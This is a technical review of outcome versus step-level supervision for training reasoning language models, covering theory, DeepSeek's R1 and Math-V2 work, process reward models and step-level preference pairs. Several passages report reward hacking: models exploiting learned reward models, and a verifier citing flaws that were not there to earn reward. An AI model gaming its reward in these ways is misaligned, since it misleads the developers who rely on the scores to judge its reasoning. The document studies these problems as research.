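*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from one total reward per example (outcome supervision) takes only modestly more data than learning from a reward for every step (process supervision). This addresses a separate worry about credit assignment, that one mark at the end of 20 steps seems to carry far less information than 20 marks and so should take far more data to learn from. The main theorem shows that outcome supervision needs more data by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps H, such as H³, which grows far more slowly than 2^H.

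In their setting, a learner at step h is in a state s_h and takes an action a_h, which earns a true reward r*(s_h, a_h). The outcome R is the sum of these rewards over all H steps. The learner sees n past attempts, or trajectories, and only the total for each. It then looks for the step rewards that best explain the totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2,$$

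where 𝓡 is a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The learner can fill in the missing step rewards with these estimates and hand the data to any algorithm designed for process supervision.

The theorem bounds the resulting error. For any policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, let J(π) be its true average total reward and J_r̂(π) the average according to the estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ,

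$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi) \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where the symbol ≲ hides a constant. Doubling the number of steps therefore calls for about eight times as much data for the same guarantee, if C(π) stays the same.

C(π), the coverage condition, measures how much more often the new policy takes any given action in any given state than the policy that produced the data did. Earlier analyses often compared whole trajectories, which can give a much larger number. For example, a task might have 20 steps, with one state per step and two possible actions in each state. If the old policy chose at random and the new one always takes the first action, that action is twice as common as before in each state, so C(π) is 2. The full sequence of 20 first actions is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as common.

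The smaller number is surprisingly sufficient, since the estimates could be too high at one step and too low at another and still give the right total. Jia and colleagues show that such cancelling is limited in states that appear often in the data. Many openings lead into such a state and many continuations lead out of it, and once the state is fixed, the continuation doesn't depend on the opening. If an error varied between openings, some continuations would fail to cancel it, and it would show up in the totals.

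The result extends to DPO. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the summed step rewards as the hidden reward, DPO's shortfall from the best policy has a bound of the same form, multiplied by V e^{2V}, where V is the largest possible total reward. The proof assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy, and that every policy under consideration gives each trajectory a probability within a bounded factor of the reference model's. IRPO's pairs don't quite fit the Bradley-Terry model, because the right solution always wins and tied pairs never appear.

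If the learner can also restart from a partial solution, it can get step scores from outcomes more directly. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage of a step, which is how much it raises the expected final reward, works as a step reward and leads to the same best policy. Using the expected final reward itself can mislead the learner, which loses at least a third of the maximum reward in an example they constructed.

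### How far the theorem reaches

The coverage condition is much less helpful for language models. When DPO trains on text, the state is everything written so far, so two solutions to the clips problem that differ in their first word never share a state again, even if both later halve 48. The last state contains the whole solution, so C(π) becomes the ratio for whole trajectories. In the 20-step example, it would rise from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues concede this and point to settings such as robotics, where different paths lead to the same state. Process supervision depends on the same coverage, so its comparison with outcome supervision still holds, but neither has a useful guarantee in this case.

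The theorem supports using answer labels to find steps that affect the answer, but not to find flaws that don't, because it assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. The model falsely claimed that the rhombus is a square but still got 480, so its chain has the same total as a flawless one. If the true rewards included a penalty for each unsound step, the total would have to include those penalties too, and an answer label doesn't.

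Even for credit assignment, it matters whether step rewards add up to the total reward. Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that when they do, outcome supervision needs more examples by a factor of H, the number of steps. A 20-step task therefore needs roughly 20 times as many examples, though outcome labels might be cheap enough to make up for this.

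They then considered outcomes that are 1 only if every step succeeds, which seems closer to a mathematical derivation. Even with good coverage, a learner may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories. In the hard cases only one sequence of actions earns the reward, so almost every trajectory gets a 0 and provides almost no information. For 20 steps, Ren and Xie's bound implies that a learner needs more than 260,000 trajectories to guarantee a result within 1/8 of the best possible. This is a worst case. A model that already solves a problem in 60% of its attempts gets plenty of information from the labels, but one that almost never solves it is much closer to the hard case.

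Results are similarly split when the learner collects its own data, as in GRPO. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes almost as efficiently as from step rewards under a related coverage condition. It also constructs two-step problems, with rewards that depend on d unknown numbers, where the data needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with outcomes alone. A thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), derives a gap of order n/log n for the related task of learning to verify a chain of n steps, and reports a measured ratio of 6.7 for 20-step chains. These results concern how much data is needed in theory, and direct comparisons are needed to determine which kind of reward trains better models.

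### Reward models that read the whole chain

Answer labels can also distinguish between two correct solutions indirectly, through a model trained on those labels. An outcome reward model takes a problem and a complete solution as input and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It can score two solutions ending in 72 differently even though they have the same training label, because its input includes the full solution but not the reference answer.

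If the model can't work out the answer to a new problem with certainty, it has to go by signs in the text. Training pushes its score towards

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{features the model can detect}).$$

Suppose the reward model can tell sound chains from unsound ones but can't solve the problem itself. With the success rates used above, it would give a sound chain ending in 72 a score of 0.9 and an unsound one a score of 0.3. Someone building preference pairs could then choose the higher-scoring of two solutions that reach the right answer, which the labels alone don't allow.

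This ranking exists only because the outcome reward model can't perfectly predict which answers are right. If it could, it would give both chains a score of 1, so improving its predictions eventually removes the differences. The scores also need not reflect whether the reasoning is sound. If long solutions are right more often, length will raise the score, and the shortcut that works 95% of the time would score above careful reasoning. The averaging argument has the same weakness, since both approaches reward whatever predicts a right answer.

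### What DeepSeek did, and what it did next

The strongest practical evidence for answer checks comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), in which Guo, Yang and colleagues trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO, using 16 samples per question. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the output followed a set format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model began to check its own work and try alternative approaches without being rewarded for either.

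Guo and colleagues decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether these scored outcomes or steps. They had observed reward hacking in large-scale training, where the model being trained finds ways to get high scores from the reward model without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already given resistance to manipulation as a reason to use fixed rules wherever possible.

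R1's developers tried process reward models early in the project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which uses R1 as a case study, lists their reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step scorer is also open to reward hacking and needs retraining. These are practical objections to the step scorers of the time. They don't imply that an answer label can distinguish good reasoning from bad, and the reward hacking objection applies equally to learned outcome reward models.

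R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but its reward did not penalize this if the answer was right. For the final R1 model, Guo and colleagues added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the chains more readable but slightly lowered performance. They also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but added these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

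By November 2025, DeepSeek's own researchers had called final-answer rewards fundamentally limited. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) credits these rewards with taking models from poor results to near-perfect scores on competitions such as the AIME within a year. But it points out that a right answer can come from flawed reasoning, and that a proof often has no final answer to check. Models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often approved obviously flawed ones.

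Their alternative was a learned verifier that reads a whole proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier for matching their scores. The proof-writing model then trained on the verifier's scores, again with GRPO. Each proof gets a single score rather than one for each step, but that score depends on the reasoning.

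The verifier's reward had the same problem as final-answer rewards, because the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. They also kept retraining the verifier as the proofs improved, which took resources that the R1 team had wanted to save. Using heavy computation at test time, the resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

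## The case for scoring each step

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier reads a whole proof and gives it one score. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, so it can rank two solutions with the same answer and locate the error in a wrong one. Advocates of PRMs want training to reward good steps directly, instead of relying on answer labels to favor them on average. Step labels are hard to get because no simple program can check a step the way it can check a final answer.

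### From step scores to a score for the chain

A PRM takes in a problem and a solution split into steps, often at line breaks. At the end of each step it outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Most PRMs are language models with some further training. If y_t is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and p_t is the PRM's score, training on a solution with T steps minimises

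$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y_t\log p_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\big].$$

Ranking whole solutions takes one number per solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the step scores and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct. Other developers take the lowest score or the average. With invented step scores, four solutions to the clips problem might compare like this:

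| Solution ending in 72 | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, three steps | 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Two errors that cancel | 0.10, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Sound, ten steps | 0.95 each | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps, one of them wrong | nine at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

All four solutions have the same answer label. The second gives half of 48 as 36 and then adds up two months at 36 each, and every rule ranks it below the sound three-step solution. The rules rank the longer solutions differently. The product penalises a sound solution for having ten steps, while the average drops only slightly when there is one clear error among nine good steps. In practice the choice between minimum and product may not matter much. When Lightman and colleagues used a PRM to pick the best of 1,860 solutions per problem,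 the product gave 78.2% right answers and the minimum 77.6%.

### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of answer labels and step labels. It used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, defined as a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. All steps before the mistake counted as correct and all later ones as incorrect. After some cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

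They also measured two kinds of error. Answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of solutions with a correct final answer in which human raters found at least one wrong step. They sampled 96 solutions per problem from each model and selected one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training data | Selection | Answer error | Reasoning error |
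|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions picked by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

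The first two rows have almost the same answer error, so testing answers alone would have missed the difference in reasoning. But the reasoning figures are rough. For the first row, the reasoning error rate was 7.9% if both raters had to flag a solution and 31.7% if one was enough. Some of the errors are also more like garbled sentences than bad logic. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly gets six masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reaches the right total for two days.

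Step labels helped only slightly more than an outcome reward model did, with error rates of 3.5% and 4.4% respectively. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, which probably explains the small difference. They suspect that it was easier for the model to learn to recognise correct steps than to compute the answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

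Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels and used harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mostly showed them solutions with wrong answers but high scores from the current PRM, because such a solution must contain a mistake the PRM had missed. The finished PRM chose right answers more often than an outcome reward model or a majority vote. On 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

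The two reward models had trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled test. They used the large PRM in place of human labelers and labelled the same solutions in three ways: by the first wrong step, by whether any step was wrong, and by the final answer alone. Labels for the first wrong step produced the best reward models at every data size. The large PRM's labels for whole solutions came second, and answer checks came last. The whole-solution labels probably beat answer checks because the large PRM could reject false positives, solutions with the right answer but unsound reasoning. Lightman and colleagues thought this made answer checks look worse than they should, because false positives are "arguably over-emphasized in the MATH dataset". That is a fair caution about other domains, but it also implies that false positives were common enough in MATH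 to do measurable harm.

Neither experiment tested whether the PRM picks the sounder of two right solutions, since both counted only final answers. PRM800K also has relatively few examples for that purpose, because only 14.2% of its solutions end in the right answer. Lightman and colleagues' main argument was about credit assignment in wrong solutions. They also argued that step labels are safer because they reward reasoning that people have endorsed. Uesato and colleagues made a similar argument but noted that a model's written steps may not reflect its internal computation.

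### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with rollouts, completions sampled from a partial solution. They cut a solution off after step t, had a model finish it N times, and checked the resulting answers a_1, …, a_N against the reference answer a*. The soft estimate is the share that were right:

$$\hat v_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=a^*].$$

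The hard estimate is 1 if any completion was right and 0 otherwise. With N = 8, this produced labels for about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions without human annotators.

Hard estimates from four rollouts agreed with human labels on 86% of 160 GSM8K steps. Choosing from 256 solutions per problem by a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the resulting process reward model picked a right answer for 47.0% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for majority voting.

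But a rollout label measures the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. Suppose a solution claims that half of 48 is 36, and the model corrects the error in one completion out of five. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the hard estimate will probably mark the false step as good. On a hard problem, if the model finishes correctly only 5% of the time even after a valid step, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the valid step gets a 0. More rollouts make the second error less likely and the first more likely, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell when they used more than four. False steps are also more likely to be marked as good when the model is better at correcting itself.

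Rollout values are especially weak at comparing two right solutions. Let v_t be the true chance of success after step t. One natural score for a step is the gain v_t − v_{t−1}, and over a whole solution the gains add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-v_{t-1})=v_T-v_0.$$

When a solution reaches the right answer, v_T is 1, and v_0 depends only on the problem, so all such solutions to a problem get the same total, just as they would with an answer label. Taking the minimum of the v_t can break the tie, but it favors easy routes over sound ones. A careful derivation might include a step from which the model succeeds only 30% of the time, while an unsound shortcut never falls below 80%.

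### Labels from a judge

A language model can also read the solution and mark each step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared this with the other sources of labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from each source, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the language-model judge, and ran two tests. The first checked whether the solution a PRM picked from eight had the correct final answer. The second, ProcessBench, required the PRM to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score (F1) is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on flawless ones (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, 2026), so a PRM that approves everything gets zero.

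| Source of step labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels produced by far the best PRM for finding errors, with the least data. On the new data, training on the judge's labels worked better than training on rollout labels for the same solutions. The order reverses when the PRMs are used to pick right answers, and a plain majority vote (66.2%) beat all four of them at that task. Zhang and colleagues explain that a PRM gets no credit on this test for marking down a right answer with flawed reasoning. The differences are only about a point, so some of the reversal may be noise. Still, it is risky to judge a PRM by how often it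 picks right answers, as much of the earlier work did.

They also found that PRMs trained on rollouts chose solutions best using only the last step's score, while the minimum or product of all the step scores worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. This fits the difference in what the labels measure. For a PRM trained on rollouts, the last score of a finished solution estimates whether the answer is right, which an outcome reward model already does.

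Rollouts are still useful as a check on the judge. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both methods agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and training on it worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels.

### Step scores from answer labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found a way to get step scores without labelling any steps. They train an outcome reward model on answer labels, but define its reward as r(y) = β log ρ(y), using the same probability ratio ρ as the DPO loss. This reward splits into one term for each step s_t:

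$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})}.$$

A step gets a positive score if the trained model finds it more likely than the reference model does. The running total of these scores has a useful meaning:

$$q_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_i=\beta\log\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,s_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

The expectation is taken over all the ways the reference model could finish the solution. The formula holds because the probability ratio for the unwritten part averages to 1 over those endings. q_t is therefore a kind of average of the final reward, which approaches the ordinary average when β is large and the maximum when β is small. This places it between a soft and a hard rollout estimate.

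The method avoids the heavy computation that rollouts require. A ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 extra completions, and Yuan and colleagues report that the rollout method takes 38.8 times as much total compute as training an outcome reward model. Their PRMs, trained on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, picked right answers on MATH more often than their own version of the rollout method. Adding rollout labels did not improve the results further.

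Like a rollout label, q_t estimates future reward, so a bad step can still score well if the model easily recovers from it. When Zhang and colleagues tested two PRMs of this kind, both scored about 31 on ProcessBench and classified fewer than half of the error-free GSM8K solutions as correct. The cut-off may partly explain these results, since no value of a log-probability ratio naturally separates correct steps from wrong ones.

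### Allowing for errors that the solution repairs

An alternative is to learn the validity of the steps from answer labels, using some assumption about how the two are related. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assume that a solution is correct exactly when all its steps are. Their PRM estimates the probability u_t that an error has occurred by step t, combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution, and compares it with the answer label. Taking the largest u_t would match the assumption most directly, but the PRM then put all its information into the last score and gave trivial scores to the earlier steps. They therefore use a weighted average, Σ w_t u_t, with weights

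$$w_t=\frac{e^{u_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\alpha}},$$

where a small α concentrates the weight on the most suspect steps. They prove that, for small enough α and under a mild condition on the data, only the true step labels minimise the expected loss.

The proof requires a correct label for each whole solution, but a label based on the final answer is wrong when unsound reasoning reaches the right answer. If an unsound solution ends in the right answer, 72, the label implies that all its steps are valid, including the claim that half of 48 is 36. Training then pushes the PRM to score that claim as valid.

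*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) avoids this assumption by letting a solution go wrong and recover. For each step, the PRM predicts a break probability b_t, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability m_t, that it mends an earlier error. If g_t is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

$$g_t=g_{t-1}(1-b_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\,m_t,\qquad g_0=1.$$

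Training on an answer label maximises the total probability of every state sequence that fits it:

$$P(z_T=c)=\sum_{z_1,\dots,z_{T-1}}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(z_t\mid z_{t-1}).$$

Here z_t is the state after step t, and c is "valid" for a right answer and "invalid" for a wrong one.

A two-step example shows what the PRM can learn about the first step from a right answer. Suppose b₁ is 0.6, so the reasoning has a 40% chance of being valid after the first step. The second step has a 10% chance of breaking valid reasoning and a 30% chance of repairing invalid reasoning. A right answer could then come from valid reasoning throughout, with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, or from an error and a repair, with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The right answer raises the chance that the first step was valid from 40% to 67%. If repair were impossible, that chance would rise to 100%. If repair had a 90% chance,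 it would stay at 40%, and the PRM could learn nothing about the first step from the answer.

More generally, the answer's influence on an earlier step is multiplied by 1 − b_t − m_t at each step in between. In the trained PRM the median factor was 0.09, so a label typically has little effect on steps more than one or two from the end, though some steps pass on much more. Blocking answer labels from affecting earlier steps during training lowered the ProcessBench score by 4 points, so even this limited influence helps.

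The full method reached 65.8 on ProcessBench using a fifth of PRM800K plus answer labels. Step labels alone gave 58.3 and answer labels alone 56.2. Assuming that later steps never repair earlier errors lowered the score by 1.3 points, so most of the gain came from combining the two kinds of label. One weakness is that training still treats a right answer as a sign that the reasoning ended in a valid state, so if two errors cancel, the second can be mistaken for a repair. The human step labels help guard against this, as does the use of another reward model to filter doubtful solutions out of the answer-labelled data.

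### How well current scorers find errors

Scorers have improved a great deal since 2023, but they are weakest on flawed solutions with right answers. Zhang and colleagues took these cases from ProcessBench and measured how often each PRM identified the error:

| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Errors found behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels (*Math-Shepherd*), 7B | 31.5 | 13.9% |
| Log-probability ratios (EurusPRM-Stage2), 7B | 31.3 | 27.4% |
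| Human labels (PRM800K), 7B | 56.5 | 38.2% |
| Judge and rollouts in agreement, 7B | 73.5 | 53.9% |
| Judge and rollouts in agreement, 72B | 78.3 | 58.1% |

The right-hand column averages over four problem sets, one of which had only seven such solutions. On the largest, with 259, the best PRM found 64.5% of the errors. It also wrongly found errors in about 13% of flawless solutions. In the earlier example, where six sound and four unsound solutions reach the right answer, it would catch two or three of the unsound ones and probably reject one of the sound ones. This improves on an answer label, which catches none, but any preference pairs built from the scores would still be quite noisy.

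More recent results show slower progress. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a ProcessBench score of 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter PRM that writes an analysis of each step before judging it, below the 78.3 of the much larger model from January 2025. The highest score in the comparison is 87.9, from OpenAI's o1-mini acting as a judge. Since o1-mini dates from 2024, current frontier models would presumably score higher. On PRMBench, another test of error finding, the PRM scored 74.6 and the best judge in the comparison, an early Gemini reasoning model, scored 70.3. The task seems harder outside mathematics. On records of AI agents carrying out tasks, the PRM found the earliest faulty step only 54% of the time.

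Their PRM also uses the steps that come after the one it is scoring. Most PRMs use only the solution so far, so they can mark a detour as an error even though the solution later corrects it. In the analysis in *GPRM*, a scorer misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. Using later steps requires nothing extra when the solutions are already complete, as they are when someone builds preference pairs. But it could bring back some of the rollout problem if a bad step gets a higher score because the solution turned out well.

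### Noise, cost, boundaries and gaming

Critics of step scoring point to noisy labels, and the evidence on rollouts bears them out. Some newer methods try to live with the noise. *SCAN* (2025) treats rollout labels as noisy data and tries to clean them. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) has the PRM predict both a score μ and a measure κ of how much to trust it. It then ranks steps by

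$$\mu-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}},$$

with λ = 0.5. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.78 if κ is 99 and 0.70 if κ is 3, so doubtful steps count for less. This helps with random noise. It can't be expected to fix a systematic error, such as rollouts approving every mistake that the model knows how to correct.

The compute needed to score each step is a weaker objection than it used to be. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search for the first error, which the earlier OmegaPRM method introduced. The search runs rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution, then repeats this in the half that must contain the error, so a ten-step solution needs about four sets of rollouts instead of ten. It assumes that no completion succeeds after the first error, so it can also misplace that error when the model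 recovers. The log-probability method needs no rollouts.

Defining a step is harder. Splitting at line breaks can spread one argument over several steps or put several claims in the same step. *StepWiser* (2025) divides the chain into coherent chunks and trains a judge to reason about each chunk before giving a verdict. This should help with boundaries, but it leaves open what counts as correct after an error, since a later step may follow perfectly from a false premise. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) handles this ambiguity in the usual way, by defining the target as the position of the first error. That convention suits short solutions better than the long chains of current reasoning models, which often make a mistake, notice it and start again.

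The most serious objection to scoring each step is that a model in training may learn to raise its scores without reasoning better. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards in R1 partly for this reason. Results from Wang and colleagues in 2023 may show the problem. Reinforcement learning with step scores from their process reward model (PRM) raised Mistral-7B from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% using an outcome reward model. Before this training, the PRM was better than a majority vote at choosing among the model's solutions to MATH-500 (37.3% against 35.1%), but afterwards it was worse (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues concluded that the PRM was no longer strong enough for the improved model, but the same pattern would appear if the model had learned to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

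One response is to keep the scorer up to date. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that uses log-probability ratios as step rewards and keeps retraining the reward model on fresh solutions from the model in training. Since this needs only answer labels, it is much cheaper than collecting new step labels. It doesn't remove the underlying gap, because unsound solutions with right answers still count as correct.

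Another reply is to use the scorer sparingly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* did this in its reinforcement learning test, where the PRM scored steps only when all eight sampled solutions to a problem had failed, a case in which GRPO gets no signal. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 59.2% before training and 63.0% after ordinary GRPO. Adding the paper's new PRM raised it to 65.4%, but adding a standard PRM trained only on human step labels lowered it to 59.0%, so the weaker scorer erased the whole gain from answer rewards. Because the PRMs scored only failed attempts, none of these runs tested whether step scores can teach a model to prefer the sounder of two correct solutions.

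## Building preference pairs from single steps

Step scores can filter or rank finished solutions. They can also show where to cut them, so that a preference pair contains only the part of the reasoning that went wrong. An answer label doesn't show where the error is, which correct solution to pair with a given wrong one, or which of two correct solutions is better. Cutting solutions by step score helps most with the first two and less with the third.

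Suppose a correct solution to the clips problem has three steps. Natalia sold 48 clips in April. Half of 48 is 24, so she sold 24 in May. The total is 48 + 24 = 72. A wrong solution has the same first step, then gives half of 48 as 26 and ends with 48 + 26 = 74. Its only error is in the second step, since the addition in the third is correct.

Three methods build these pairs differently. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares one wrong step with one corrected step. *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) rejects a single step but rewards everything that follows from a better one. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) starts from a correct solution and makes the model go wrong partway through.

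| Method | Text that both sides share | Chosen text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | The problem | All three steps, ending in 72 | All three steps, ending in 74 |
| Step-DPO | The problem and step 1 | "Half of 48 is 24" | "Half of 48 is 26" |
| Self-Explore | The problem and step 1 | "Half of 48 is 24. 48 + 24 = 72" | "Half of 48 is 26" |
| Step-Controlled DPO, cut after step 2 | The problem, step 1 and "Half of 48 is 24" | "48 + 24 = 72" | "So she sold 24 altogether" |

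### Correcting the first wrong step

Lai and colleagues argue that plain DPO helps little with long derivations because most wrong solutions start well and go wrong midway, so rejecting the whole text also punishes good steps. Their loss is the DPO loss applied to one step. If the first k − 1 steps, s_{<k}, are correct, it is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}\right),$$

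where s_w is the corrected step and s_l is the wrong one. A shared opening cancels in ordinary DPO too, but independently sampled solutions rarely share much of one. Step-DPO guarantees it, and also drops everything after the disputed step.

To build the data, Lai and colleagues had the model solve problems in numbered steps and kept the solutions with wrong answers. GPT-4 or a person then found the first error in each solution. The model continued several times from the steps before that error, and the researchers used the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer as the chosen step. This gave about 10,000 pairs.

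The method locates the error, and because the model writes a correction for each wrong solution, no suitable right solution has to be found to pair with it. The method never compares two right solutions. It also uses the final answer to pick the corrected step, and that step can be wrong even if the answer is right. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a further check by GPT-4 or a person.

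With 5,000 training pairs, Step-DPO raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 61.7% to 64.1% on MATH, while plain DPO raised it to 62.5%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 54.8% before training, 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO. The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so the smaller model solved 40 more problems with Step-DPO than with DPO. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) later tested Step-DPO on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Full-Step-DPO*. They mostly found gains of about a point, but the MATH score of a Llama 3 model fell from 32.6% to 31.8%. Because they tested Step-DPO only on models of this size, the evidence that it helps larger models more still comes from the original experiments.

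Lai and colleagues also show that Step-DPO widens the margin between chosen and rejected steps. As with ordinary DPO, a wider margin doesn't establish that the chosen steps became more likely. Pairs of steps that differ in a single digit seem especially vulnerable to this problem, given the earlier finding that it is worst for similar pairs.

Another criticism is that pairing at the first error explores too little of the space of possible reasoning, though *CPL* (2024), which makes this criticism, grants that such pairing may give more accurate preferences. *CPL* builds estimates of how much each step helps into the DPO loss, so pairs with a large difference in these estimates can count for more.

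### Finding or making errors without a judge

Self-Explore uses rollouts from the model being trained instead of GPT-4. It takes a wrong solution and samples four completions from each step. The first step from which no completion reaches the right answer is called the "first pit" and becomes the rejected text. The chosen text is a complete, correct continuation from just before the pit. If every step has at least one completion that reaches the right answer, the method discards the solution.

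Rollouts measure a step's chance of success, not its validity, so a pit is not quite the same as an error. If one of the four completions recovers from the claim that half of 48 is 26, the search passes over that step and may mark the addition as the pit. The false claim then becomes part of the shared opening, and the chosen text is a continuation that still reached 72. On a hard problem, a valid step can become the rejected text because the model rarely succeeds from it.

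Hwang and colleagues also increased the number of completions per step from four to 32 with Mistral-7B. On MATH, the average position of the pit moved from step 1.86 to step 3.13, but accuracy fell slightly, from 17.5% to 17.1%. They suggest that a step can be worth avoiding even if the model could still reach the correct answer from it. Avoiding such steps may improve accuracy, but it also means the method teaches the model to avoid steps it handles badly as well as steps that are false.

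An average position of 1.86 also implies that at least 14% of the pits were at the first step. In these cases the two solutions share only the problem, and Self-Explore falls back on the original correct solution as the chosen text. That solution was picked as the available one with the largest edit distance from the wrong solution, so the pair again differs in wording and method as well as correctness.

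Step-Controlled DPO creates errors instead of searching for them. Lu and colleagues cut off a correct solution after a random step and had the model continue at a higher temperature until it produced a wrong answer. An abrupt, lasting rise in temperature could produce garbled text, so they started at 1.1 and added 0.05 per step, up to 1.4. The DPO loss covers everything after the cut in both the correct and the incorrect solution. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones to keep the general form of the solutions in order.

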